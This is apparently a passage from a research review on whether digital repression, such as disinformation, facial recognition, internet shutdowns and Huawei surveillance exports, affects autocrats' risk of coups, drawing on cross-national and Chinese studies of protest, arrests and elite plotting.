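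Their explanation is that disinformation can help rulers justify purging rival elites, deter them from mobilising and silence them. A ruler could, for example, spread a false story that a popular general had sold secrets to a foreign power. Other officers might then accept the general's arrest, and anyone planning to object would have reason to fear the same treatment.

However, Yoo and Moon's result is about the ruler's survival, and they infer the role of the elite from it. Disinformation could also keep a ruler in office by discouraging protest or by misleading voters before an election. Their term "opposition elites" could cover opposition politicians as well as insiders with the power to stage a coup. To show that disinformation helps rulers survive by affecting insiders, a study would need to find that it led to fewer coup attempts or defections, or that purges did less damage to rulers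 who used it.

Some evidence also goes against one part of the explanation. Baturo and Olar directly measured dismissals and reshuffles of officials in autocracies, including in communist Politburos (the small committees at the top of communist parties). They argue that dismissals weaken individual members of the elite but increase conflict and uncertainty among the rest, which reduces the ruler's chances of survival. Moving officials between posts works better, in their view, because officials then find it harder to coordinate but still have a reason to want the regime to continue.

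If disinformation makes purges easier, it could therefore put rulers at risk by encouraging them to purge. Both findings could still be true, because disinformation might reduce the damage from each dismissal by making the victim look guilty, or it might help rulers in ways unrelated to purges. Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities using survival data alone, but they could by combining disinformation scores with records of dismissals.

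In *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, Sato and Wiebrecht (2024) used a larger sample, covering 148 countries from 2000 to 2022. In autocracies, they studied whether a period of democratisation began, which they define as a substantial and sustained improvement in V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. The predicted yearly chance of such a period beginning fell from 10% at the lowest level of government disinformation to 0% at the highest. Unlike Frantz and colleagues' result for regime collapse, this result held when they compared countries with themselves over time. It also held when they used measures of disinformation from up to four years earlier.

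Sato and Wiebrecht conclude that disinformation helps dictators remain in power, but they measured whether democratisation began, not whether the dictator survived. If a general overthrows a president and rules as a dictator, their outcome is the same as if the president had stayed. They included coups only as a control variable in one of their checks.

They also tried to account for other factors that might explain the result. They used differences in communications technology in 1500 and the worldwide spread of the internet to predict how many people in each country are online today. This can help separate the effect of disinformation from that of internet use. But it does not create random variation in disinformation itself, so governments that already faced little pressure to democratise may simply have lied more. With the same method, they found no effect of disinformation on mobilisation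 for or against democracy in autocracies, so how it might prevent democratisation remains unclear.

Neither disinformation study directly tests Frantz and colleagues' results, because the repression index leaves out government disinformation. A government could score low on the index and still run a large disinformation campaign.

### Studies with coups as the outcome

No published cross-national study appears to estimate the effect of digital repression on coup attempts, successful coups or elite splits. Newer research addresses other topics. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023) covers internet use, censorship and protest in 151 countries, and *Online government disinformation, censorship, and civil conflict in authoritarian regimes* (2025) examines civil conflict. Talgatova concludes that researchers do not definitively understand how controlling information affects regimes' overall long-term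 stability.

Missing data cannot fully explain why no such study exists. A researcher could combine the expert ratings with a list of coup attempts. Including failed attempts and coups that replaced the leader but kept the regime would give more cases than the four coups that ended regimes. Secret surveillance and foiled plots would still be hard to record, but a first estimate is possible.

Research on conventional repression gives a reason to study coups separately. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II* quotes a study by Christian Davenport, Babak Rezaee Daryakenari and Reed Wood of how leaders in Africa and Latin America lost power between 1990 and 2006. They argue that leaders are vulnerable to a coup when repression seems weaker than a challenge would normally call for, and more likely to fall to a revolution when it is far harsher than that.

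If the same pattern holds for digital tools, an increase in repression could make a coup less likely and a revolution more likely, and the two effects could cancel out in a study of regime collapse. The pattern also suggests the amount of repression matters less than how it compares with the threat. Blocking one website might look decisive during a small strike and feeble during a national uprising, but a yearly repression score could be the same for both.

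The argument may not apply to digital repression. Officers can see when police fail to clear a square, and may conclude that the ruler is weak, but they may not know how many messages the government intercepts. A shutdown is visible to everybody, so it could also make the ruler look weak. Secret surveillance could make a plot harder to organise without changing how strong officers think the ruler is.

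### Sudan, Myanmar and Gabon after 2017

Frantz and colleagues rank 89 regimes from the lowest average digital repression to the highest between 2000 and 2017. Several of these regimes later had coups, including Gabon (ranked 50th), Sudan (79th) and Myanmar (84th). The army removed Sudan's ruler, Omar al-Bashir, in April 2019 after months of protest. Coups followed in Myanmar in 2021 and Gabon in 2023.

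These cases show that coups can happen under heavy digital repression. They do not show whether it makes coups more or less likely, because they include only countries that had coups. Nine regimes that ranked at least as high as Sudan were still in power at the end of 2017. By the end of 2025, two of them had experienced a successful coup and seven had not (those in Tajikistan, China, the United Arab Emirates, South Sudan, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and North Korea).

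The rankings are also averages over many years, so they may not describe the government that fell. Myanmar's average includes years of strict military censorship before 2011. The government the army overthrew in 2021 was led by elected civilians who shared power with the generals, and the internet had been much more open under it. In Sudan, protests and an economic crisis put pressure on Bashir at the same time, so the effect of digital tools on his fall cannot be isolated. The index did not score the transitional government that followed him, which a second coup removed in 2021.

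A fairer check would divide all the regimes still in power at the end of 2017, about 50, into a more repressive and a less repressive half. Sudan, Myanmar and Chad (ranked 62nd) fall in the more repressive half, and Gabon falls in the less repressive half. In Chad, the army installed the president's son after the president died in 2021, which some lists count as a coup. Including Chad, there are again four coups, split three to one. If digital repression had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur 62.5% of the time.

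## What surveillance technology does to protest and targeted repression

Protests and political arrests are common, so they allow much stronger tests than four coups do. Researchers have tracked Chinese prefectures and counties as their police acquired new surveillance systems, and countries around the world as they received Huawei equipment. None of them tested the effect on coups, but their studies are the best evidence on how the technology works against citizens, and a starting point for judging how it might work against insiders.

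### Protest and violence across autocracies

Frantz and colleagues used their digital repression index to study protest as well as regime collapse. In their sample, an autocracy had a 58% chance of facing at least one anti-government protest in a given year. They again compared each regime with itself, used the previous year's repression score, and adjusted for digital capacity, population, online media use, the ruler's time in office and the time since the last protest.

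A regime with a score one unit higher was 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to face a protest in a given year. For a typical regime, that is a drop from 58% to between 52% and 54%. Between 2001 and 2017, the effect on whether any protest occurred weakened, while the effect on the number of protests grew stronger. Governments may have become less able to prevent a first protest but better at preventing more from following.

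Software that prevents protests might reduce a government's need for force, but surveillance might also make force more attractive by helping police identify whom to arrest. Frantz and colleagues compared yearly changes in digital repression with yearly changes in an index of torture and political killings, and found that the two rose together, even when they excluded civil wars and years in which a regime collapsed. Digital repression also helped predict later violence, but violence did not help predict later digital repression. In Egypt, for example, the government put software on dissidents' phones that revealed their emails, locations and contacts. The attacks began in 2016 and had led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures by late 2019.

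Both measures come from the same institute's expert surveys, so they may reflect the same general impressions of a government. Violence can also suppress protest, but Frantz and colleagues left it out of their main protest models because they regard it as partly a result of digital repression. Torture and killings may therefore account for some of the 4 to 6 points. The violence index also counts a tortured student and an executed general towards the same score, so the result doesn't show whether surveillance led to more violence against insiders.

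### Weather, protest and facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger design to study whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. The researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government procurement contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They then compared prefectures, the level of government between provinces and counties, in each quarter of the year.

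A simple comparison of prefectures with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because the police buy it in response to unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in the data), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem, in four steps:

1. They collected 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, for every prefecture. They also recorded whether unrest was taking place elsewhere in China that day, because the weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest.
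2. They used LASSO, a method that selects the most useful predictors from a long list, to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The top one was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.
3. They added up the predicted unrest for each prefecture and quarter. A high value means that conditions favoured protest for reasons unrelated to what the local police had bought.
4. They tested whether favourable conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

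In simplified form, the model in the last step is

Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + controls.

The variable AI is the prefecture's stock of police facial-recognition contracts up to the previous quarter. The controls account for fixed differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country at once. The main coefficient, β₃, measures how much the technology weakens the effect of the weather.

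Beraja and colleagues estimated that in a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations (β₂ = 0.92). In a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less (β₃ = −0.23). The estimated reduction is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about half.

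Facial recognition reduced unrest more where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images. Beraja and colleagues put the reduction at half, although their coefficients imply about 62%. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, so identifying people probably matters more than the sight of a camera.

Unlike the weather, facial recognition purchases were under officials' control, and prefectures that bought more may also have been better governed, or more repressive in other ways. The researchers tested several of these explanations. Purchases of facial recognition by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather, so general enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the result. Past unrest did not weaken the effect either, and adjusting for police hiring barely changed the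 result. These checks make police technology the most likely cause, but something unmeasured could still be responsible, such as a network of informants recruited by the police at the same time.

Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to estimate how much unrest increases purchases, and that result was less stable. Their main estimate was 0.38, but the method divides the data at random, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24. Unrest still increased purchases, but probably by less than the main estimate implies.

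The main analysis excluded contracts signed by the central and provincial governments. It therefore measured how local authorities control local crowds and left out any system that China's leaders use to watch generals or senior party officials.

### Arrests and welfare spending in Chinese counties

Once the police can identify opponents, they can arrest them before a protest starts. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) models a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with milder grievances. The ruler therefore pays for welfare and public services for everybody, hoping the milder critics will stay at home. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper than paying everybody, so arrests should rise and public spending should fall.

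Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese surveillance programme that reached different places at different times. It connects police databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafes and stations. If someone on a watch list books a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the local police get an alert and can stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras in about 660 counties and city districts, in three waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

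The difference-in-differences method compares the change in counties that had a completed system with the change over the same period in counties that did not. Suppose yearly detentions rise from one to three in the first group and from one to two in the second. The estimated effect is one extra detention, because detentions in the first group would presumably have risen by one anyway. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties got the cameras early, which makes similar trends more plausible.

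Xu studied the effect of surveillance cameras using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, and the effect of the Golden Shield Project's first phase using county budgets from 1994 to 2007. Surveillance increased detentions and local security spending, and reduced spending on welfare and agriculture and the provision of other public goods. The central government paid for most of the project, so equipment costs alone do not explain the rise in local security spending.

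Human rights organisations compiled the detention records, so secret detentions are probably missing, and local security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. But the two measures have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. They are also consistent with Frantz and colleagues' finding that digital repression adds to physical repression rather than replacing it.

Neither measure covers the people who could carry out a coup. The budgets exclude the army and the paramilitary Armed Police, and most of the detentions were for offences such as speech and association. Xu's theory is explicitly about citizens excluded from power.

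The effects on citizens may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as people get used to the surveillance and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If so, a study of the first few years after installation would overstate the lasting effect.

### Huawei equipment in autocracies and democracies

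China's state is unusually capable, so other governments may not be able to use the same tools as effectively. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examines what happened in countries that received Huawei equipment and services. It covers 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017.

The recipients were poorer and more populous than other countries, so their repression might have developed differently even without Huawei. Carter and Carter therefore used generalised synthetic control to estimate what each recipient's repression scores would have been without the transfers. The method finds the trends shared by countries that received no transfers. It then measures how closely each recipient followed those trends before its first transfer, and uses this to project the recipient's scores forward. The estimated effect is the gap between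 the actual and projected scores.

In autocracies, the transfers increased website filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online content rose by about 10% of that gap. Carter and Carter found no consistent effect in democracies. They attribute the difference to courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society, which can stop elected governments from misusing the equipment.

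Of these outcomes, monitoring is the closest to spying on insiders, but the evidence for its increase is the least certain. Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the analysis with a form of difference-in-differences and still finds increases in filtering and shutdowns in autocracies, but not in monitoring.

The repression scores are expert ratings, and experts who see Chinese equipment arriving may assume that surveillance has increased. Carter and Carter checked for this by testing whether other kinds of Chinese engagement had the same effect, and concluded that they did not. But their results include significant increases in monitoring and arrests in autocracies that received large amounts of Chinese official finance. This doesn't settle whether the ratings are biased, because some of that money may have paid for surveillance equipment, in which case the experts could have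 been right.

The transfers had no detectable effect on the number of protests in either group. Carter and Carter ran this test to check whether better communications had caused protests, which governments then repressed. The result also means that the extra repression in autocracies did not measurably reduce protest. The estimates are too imprecise to contradict Frantz and colleagues, but they are a reason not to assume that every increase in digital repression reduces protest.

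### Unrest and coups as causes of digital repression

Governments outside China also seem to buy surveillance technology in response to unrest. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal with a Chinese supplier in the same year was about 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest. The study found no such pattern in mature democracies, or in purchases by autocracies and weak democracies from the United States.

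The measure of unrest covers about 18.4 million events, including threats, assaults and fights as well as protests, and does not separate out coups. If a junta seized power and then bought surveillance equipment, the purchase could appear in the data as a government's response to unrest.

Beraja and colleagues also found that, of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese AI than the median during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 19% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Like Sato and Wiebrecht's study, the comparison measures democratisation, not whether the ruler survived.

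Carter and Carter's models include coups only as control variables, to isolate the effect of Huawei, and were not designed to measure the effects of coups. The appendix still reports how digital repression differed in years with a successful coup, using regressions that compare each country with itself over time.

| Form of digital repression | Democracies: difference in years with a successful coup | Autocracies: difference in years with a successful coup |
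|---|---|---|
| Website filtering | +0.23 (0.11) | −0.04 (0.13) |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.21 (0.09) | +0.16 (0.11) |
| Social media monitoring | +0.47 (0.14) | +0.06 (0.13) |
| Arrests for online content | +0.61 (0.13) | +0.07 (0.11) |

The differences are in points on the expert rating scale, with standard errors in brackets. All four differences are statistically significant in democracies, but none is in autocracies. Coup attempts, which the models include as a separate variable, had no significant association with any form of digital repression in either group.

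The most likely explanation for the results in democracies is that the coup came before the repression. Officers who overthrow an elected government have to stop its supporters from organising, as in Myanmar in 2021. The regressions match coups with repression in the same year, so they cannot show which came first. But if digital repression provoked coups, it should also be higher in years when an attempt failed, and it was not. The true increase in repression after a coup may be larger than the table shows, because the models adjust for the level of democracy, which a successful coup usually lowers.

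A new ruler in an autocracy may have less to add because they inherit the previous ruler's censors and surveillance systems. The confidence intervals for autocracies rule out increases in monitoring and arrests as large as those estimated for democracies, but not an equally large increase in shutdowns.

If coups cause digital repression, comparing the two in the same year is misleading. Using the previous year's repression score does not solve the problem when one coup quickly follows another. Soldiers seized power in Mali in August 2020 and again in 2021. Mali's 2020 score covers several months after the first coup, so researchers who used it would match the second coup with repression that the first may have caused. They could reduce this problem by adjusting for recent coups or leaving out the years just after one.

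Governments might also buy surveillance technology because they fear a coup. Carter and Carter found no sign of this, since coup attempts in one year did not predict Huawei transfers in the next. But about 90% of the transfers by value were for communications, mostly telecommunications and surveillance equipment with many uses. A ruler who distrusted a few officers could instead buy spyware for their phones from another company, which the data would not include.

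### What carries over to the ruling elite

Tools that track named individuals should transfer best from monitoring citizens to monitoring officers. A system that alerts the police when a petitioner buys a ticket to Beijing could also alert them when a colonel makes an unexplained trip to another garrison. There are far fewer officers than citizens, so a government can watch each officer much more closely.

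Facial recognition is less useful against insiders than against protesters. It can identify strangers in a crowd, but a ruler already knows who the generals are and needs to learn their intentions. A camera can record that two generals met for dinner, but not whether they discussed a coup. The reduction of about a quarter in weather-driven unrest is therefore a poor guide to how much the same technology would reduce plotting.

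Protests also depend on numbers more than coups do. In Xu's theory, arresting the most committed opponents works because a protest needs them to bring in many other people. The police can miss some organisers and still keep the crowd small. A coup may need only a handful of officers in the right positions, so a ruler who misses one group of plotters could be overthrown. But because the group is small, one intercepted message could expose all its members.

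Acting on information about a disloyal general is also more dangerous. Local police in China can detain an activist at little risk to themselves, but a general may have loyal troops and colleagues who fear they will be next. Better surveillance led to more arrests in the counties Xu studied, but a ruler who discovers that a powerful commander is disloyal may decide against an arrest for fear of triggering a coup. The ruler might instead offer the commander money or a post abroad, neither of which would appear in a count of arrests.

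Some potential plotters may run the surveillance themselves. In China, Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. A smaller force with better information is an advantage against protesters but a risk when the threat comes from insiders, because the few people who can track everyone's movements could hide their own meetings or warn their friends.

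Rulers can reduce this risk by bringing in outsiders, such as foreign engineers, who have no troops and no claim to the presidency. In Uganda, according to Carter and Carter, Huawei engineers shared an office with the police and helped them intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader. But the engineers were working for the police, so if they had found evidence of a plot inside the police, they might have reported it to the plotters first.

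## How suppressing protest could raise or lower coup risk

Military officers pay attention to protests, so digital repression aimed only at citizens could still change the risk of a coup. The risk might fall because plotters have no opportunity to act when the capital is quiet, or rise because insiders who no longer fear an uprising are freer to turn on the ruler. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, though most of it comes from before governments had many digital tools.

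### Direct effects and effects through protest

The effect of digital repression on coups has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on protest × effect of protest on coups)

The total effect is the change in a regime's yearly risk of a coup attempt when its government uses more digital repression. The direct effect is the part of that change that would remain if the amount of protest stayed the same. It includes plots that the security service prevents by reading officers' messages. The effect on protest is the change in the yearly chance of a protest. Frantz and colleagues estimate that this chance falls by 4 to 6 percentage points for each extra unit on their repression index. The effect of protest on coups is the difference in coup risk between a year with a protest and an otherwise identical year without one.

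Suppose digital repression reduces protest. If protest makes coups more likely, the product in brackets is negative, and repression also lowers the risk that insiders will stage a coup. If protest makes coups less likely, the product is positive, and repression raises that risk.

The effect of protest on coups is hard to estimate because the same events can cause both. A recession can set off protests and leave soldiers unpaid in the same year, so protests and coups could rise together even if neither affected the other.

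### Protest as a signal to plotters

A general who wants to remove the ruler has to guess whether other commanders would join, because asking them is dangerous. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, built a mathematical model in which protest makes this guess easier. Citizens and members of the elite each have their own impression of how well the ruler could withstand a challenge. A large protest reflects many citizens' impressions, and the whole elite can see it. The general learns that the ruler may be weak and that every other commander has seen the same evidence. Members of the elite react more strongly than the information alone would justify, because each expects the others to react too.

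The model also implies that protests help plotters more where the media are free, and Casper and Tyson found this pattern in their data. Censorship could therefore reduce coup risk in two ways, by preventing some protests and by weakening the signal from the rest. But officers depend less on the news than other people do, since their own troops may be facing the crowd. Censorship might leave them well informed about a protest but less sure what their colleagues know.

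Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, expected protests near the capital and nonviolent protests to have the strongest effects on coup risk. Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, reports that the data cover 403 coup attempts in 150 countries between 1951 and 2005. It reports that a protest near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250%, while protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75% and violent ones by 13%.

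Peace Science Digest describes nonviolent protests as six times more effective than violent ones at bringing about a coup, but this compares how much each type raises the risk. If the risk without protest were 2%, it would be about 2.3% with a violent protest and 3.5% with a nonviolent one, which is only about one and a half times as high. The difference between protests in the capital and protests in the provinces is much larger, so an internet shutdown that prevents protest in a remote province should do little to prevent a coup.

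Unrest can also give insiders a motive for a coup. Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, argue that the elite may remove a ruler to prevent a revolution. In their model, citizens blame the ruler for hard times and prepare to revolt. The elite then replaces the ruler with one of its own members, which would be a leader-reshuffling coup, and citizens give the new ruler the benefit of the doubt.

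Dorsch and Maarek tested their argument with data on riots in 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1991 to 2007. The yearly chance of a coup or coup attempt was about 7%. When a country's riots were one standard deviation more intense, the chance was 4.4 percentage points higher. Giving extra weight to riots near the capital made this estimate more than 50% larger.

Coups can also cause riots, so Dorsch and Maarek predicted unrest from droughts in the previous two years, which a later coup could not have caused. They concluded that unrest makes coups more likely. Their method assumes that, after accounting for economic growth, droughts affect coups only through unrest. That may not be true, because a drought could also strain the government's budget and delay soldiers' pay.

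### Strikes during insurgencies

Soldiers fighting an insurgency are unlikely to side with protesters. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, argue that these soldiers tend to see peaceful dissent as a sign that the rebels are winning over the population. Some officers may then want to replace a government that seems unable to stop the dissent, but they need powerful allies. Strikes can provide those allies. They threaten profits in a way that demonstrations do not, and business owners who are losing money may support a military takeover that would end the walkouts.

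The study compares Argentina and Venezuela. In Argentina, strikes brought officers and business leaders together before the 1976 coup. Venezuela also had significant protest in the mid-1960s, but insurgents failed to mobilise the working class, business leaders did not back a coup, and officers did not attempt one during the insurgency.

Gläßel and colleagues then analysed 1,056 yearly observations from counterinsurgencies around the world between 1950 and 2005. The estimated risk of a coup attempt was 6.7% in a year with no strikes and 46.2% in a year with five, though the second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 81.3%). Demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks had no statistically significant effect. Imprecise data alone doesn't explain the result for demonstrations, because the confidence interval for one more demonstration runs from a 3% decrease in the odds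 of an attempt to an 18% increase, well below the estimated increase of about 65% for one more strike.

These models match unrest with coups in the same year, so some of the unrest could be a reaction to a coup. To check this, Gläßel and colleagues looked at the ten weeks before and after coup attempts between 1990 and 2017. Strikes increased before attempts and stayed low afterwards, but demonstrations were often a response to an attempt. Other studies that match protests and coups by year may therefore overstate how much demonstrations encourage coups.

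Outside insurgencies, all four kinds of resistance were modestly associated with more coup attempts, and strikes did not stand out. The results for insurgencies still matter because about a quarter of all coup attempts happen during them. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were all fighting jihadist insurgents when soldiers seized power there after 2020.

Digital repression may be less useful against strikes than against demonstrations, since workers at the same plant can organise in person. A long internet shutdown would also cost business owners money. If Gläßel and colleagues are right about why business owners support coups, a shutdown could give them another reason to support one.

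### When fear of an uprising protects the ruler

A coup can set off an uprising, and that risk may deter plotters even when no one is protesting. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018), in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?*, argue that infighting shows citizens that the regime is weak. If citizens revolt, they may overthrow the whole elite, including the people who removed the ruler. Some autocrats may therefore benefit from making it easier for citizens to mobilise. One way is to publish reliable economic data, which helps citizens judge the government and shows them that others have seen the same evidence.

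In their model, the elite compares two expected payoffs:

- keeping the ruler: (1 − p) × (1 − λ) × r
- removing the ruler: (1 − ωp) × λ

Here p is the chance that an uprising topples the regime if the elite keeps the ruler. Removing the ruler multiplies that chance by ω, which is greater than 1. The ruler takes a share λ, more than half, of national income, and the elite gets the rest. The term r is the extra benefit of staying united. If the regime falls, everyone in it gets nothing.

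Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and ω is 2. If p is 20%, keeping the ruler is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.384 to the elite and removing the ruler is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the elite stays loyal. Now suppose digital repression cuts p, the danger from the public, to 10%. Keeping the ruler is then worth 0.432 and removing the ruler is worth 0.48, so the elite has a reason to stage a coup.

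To test the theory, Hollyer and colleagues measured transparency by whether governments reported 240 economic variables to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. They then studied how long autocrats lasted before the military or an elite faction removed them by force or the threat of force. They counted only successful coups. Because they included those that left the regime in place, their main models have 36 or 37 coups, compared with about four in the research on regime collapse.

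In their main result, an autocrat with a transparency score one standard deviation higher had a 35% to 40% lower hazard of a coup, which is the chance that a ruler still in office loses power to one at a given time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 58% lower with one way of classifying regimes, and from about zero to 49% lower with another. For one common type of regime, the estimated risk of a coup in a new ruler's first year was about 3.25% at low transparency (the 10th percentile) and 1.75% at high transparency (the 90th percentile).

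Transparency also carried risks for autocrats. In earlier research, the same political scientists found more protests and strikes in more transparent autocracies. A transparency score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 38% to 61% higher hazard of democratisation.

The coup result is a pooled estimate, and transparency changes little within a regime over time, so it mostly compares different regimes. A competent government might be better at both collecting statistics and managing rivals. The models adjust for income per person, economic growth and past coups, but Hollyer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. When they let the effect of transparency vary with economic growth, the estimates stayed similar in size, but the confidence intervals in five of the six models included zero.

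Rulers may also become more secretive when they feel threatened. VonDoepp and Young studied 23 African countries and argue that governments harass the media more when they face threats to their power, as described in *Coups and the dynamics of media freedom* (Bjornskov, Freytag and Gutmann, 2022). If these governments also publish less economic data, secrecy could come before coups without causing them.

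Citizens can also protect a ruler by opposing the plotters. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, model a ruler who allows some media freedom for this reason. Informed citizens may protest against a bad ruler, but they may also return a good one to power. Nikita Khrushchev's rivals removed him in 1964 and completed the transfer of power before the Soviet public learned about it. When plotters tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, partly free media allowed his supporters to start mass protests the same evening, and the coup failed.

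In the model, people who already think badly of a ruler are less likely to protest against a coup, so a free press protects an unpopular ruler only if it gives citizens a reason to change their minds.

Digital communication can help a ruler rally supporters quickly. *What Makes Governments Resistant to Coups?*, a Monkey Cage blog article by Hollyer and his co-authors republished by the investigative journalism network GIJN, cites the failed 2016 coup in Turkey. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan had tried to control social media strictly, but used FaceTime and Twitter to call people onto the streets. A ruler who builds a system for shutting down the internet risks losing this option, because plotters can cut access first, as Myanmar's army did in 2021.

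Fear of an uprising is part of the direct effect in the equation because it can deter plotters even in a year with no protest. This deterrent is therefore compatible with the evidence that protests encourage coups. Hollyer and colleagues note that the elite's reasoning may change once protests have begun. If the regime might fall whatever the elite does, removing the ruler could become the safer choice.

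### How far economic data resemble an open internet

Hollyer and colleagues studied government statistics, not internet freedom. They wrote in the GIJN article that their results broadly support the idea that social media may reduce coup attempts, but that social media was too new and coups too rare to test that idea directly.

Public posts and news sites are the closest match to published statistics. An official inflation figure and a widely shared video of empty shops can both show citizens that others share their grievance, so censoring the video could have a similar effect to hiding the figure. But this works only if many people see the information and know that others have seen it. According to GIJN's article, social media can divide people into narrow groups by identity, class or ideology, in which case it may not play the same role.

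Unlike economic statistics, the internet also helps people organise, so a shutdown might reduce the elite's fear of an uprising more than economic secrecy would. Surveillance is less similar to economic secrecy, because a government can publish all its economic data and still read its citizens' messages. Surveillance could reduce the elite's fear of an uprising by making protest harder to organise, but it could also expose the elite's own plots. The transparency results are therefore more relevant to censorship than to surveillance, and are only indirect evidence about either.

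### Repression that looks too weak

How a ruler responds to a protest may matter as much as the protest itself. *Tenure through Tyranny?* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2022) used monthly data on leaders in 69 African and Latin American states to compare each government's repression with what the challenge would normally provoke. It found a greater risk of a coup when repression seemed too weak, and of a revolution when it was far too harsh. Monthly data help because a yearly score could combine a hesitant response in March with a severe crackdown in October.

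According to Inkstick Media's summary, autocrats use harsh repression partly to keep military leaders' support. Some militaries have cracked down on protests more severely than political leaders ordered. But excessive force can outrage citizens and make the regime look desperate.

These findings suggest that protest may have a small effect on coups when a government disperses the crowd quickly and a large effect when it hesitates. Digital tools could reduce the effect by helping the police respond faster, or increase it if a ruler relied on blocking websites when officers expected troops on the streets. The study cannot show which is more likely, because few people in these countries used the internet between 1990 and 2006.

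### How much of the effect can run through protest

Suppose a regime's yearly coup risk is 2% without a protest and 4% with one. These rates are assumptions, not estimates. If digital repression makes a protest 5 percentage points less likely, the change in coup risk through protest is

−0.05 × (0.04 − 0.02) = −0.001,

or a fall of 0.1 percentage points. For a regime that starts with the average 58% chance of a protest, the overall coup risk falls from 3.16% to 3.06%.

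The following results assume larger effects of protest on coups. The figures for protests near the capital increase the assumed 2% risk by nearly 250%, and those for strikes come from the counterinsurgency study.

| Event that becomes 5 points less likely | Yearly coup risk without it | Yearly coup risk with it | Change in coup risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any protest (assumed rates) | 2% | 4% | −0.1 points |
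| A protest near the capital (Johnson and Thyne) | 2% | 7% | −0.25 points |
| One strike during an insurgency (Gläßel and colleagues) | 6.7% | 10.6% | −0.2 points |
| Five strikes in a year during an insurgency (Gläßel and colleagues) | 6.7% | 46.2% | −2 points |

Only the last change is large, and a government at war would have to prevent a whole wave of strikes to achieve it. The 46.2% estimate is also very imprecise.

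Censorship could lower coup risk more by making protests less useful to plotters than by making them less frequent. In the example with assumed rates, suppose it also reduced the coup risk in a year with a protest from 4% to 3.5%. With protests in 53% of years, this would lower the overall risk by another 0.27 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from having fewer protests. But even if digital repression ended protest completely, the overall risk would fall only from 3.16% to 2%.

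A public that can mobilise helps protect a ruler from coups, and losing that protection could easily outweigh the 0.1-point benefit. A new ruler's first-year coup risk was about 1.5 points lower under high transparency than under low transparency. If digital repression removed even a tenth of that protection, coup risk would rise by 0.15 points.

If a study found that digital repression had halved this regime's coup risk, from 3.16% to 1.58%, a 5-point fall in the chance of protest would explain only about 6% of the change. Most of any change that large would have to come from repression's direct effect on the elite. That effect could lower or raise coup risk, since surveillance may stop plots, but plotters have less to fear from a silenced public.

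## Watching officers and officials before digital tools

Rulers spied on their generals long before digital surveillance existed. They planted informers in barracks, built rival armies and removed officers they did not trust. These methods act directly on the ruling elite, so they are the best available guide to how digital repression might affect coups by means other than its effect on protest.

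### The plotter's calculation

An officer deciding whether to join a coup has to weigh the rewards of success against the consequences of failure and guess how many others will join. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, built a mathematical model of this decision and fitted it to data on real coups.

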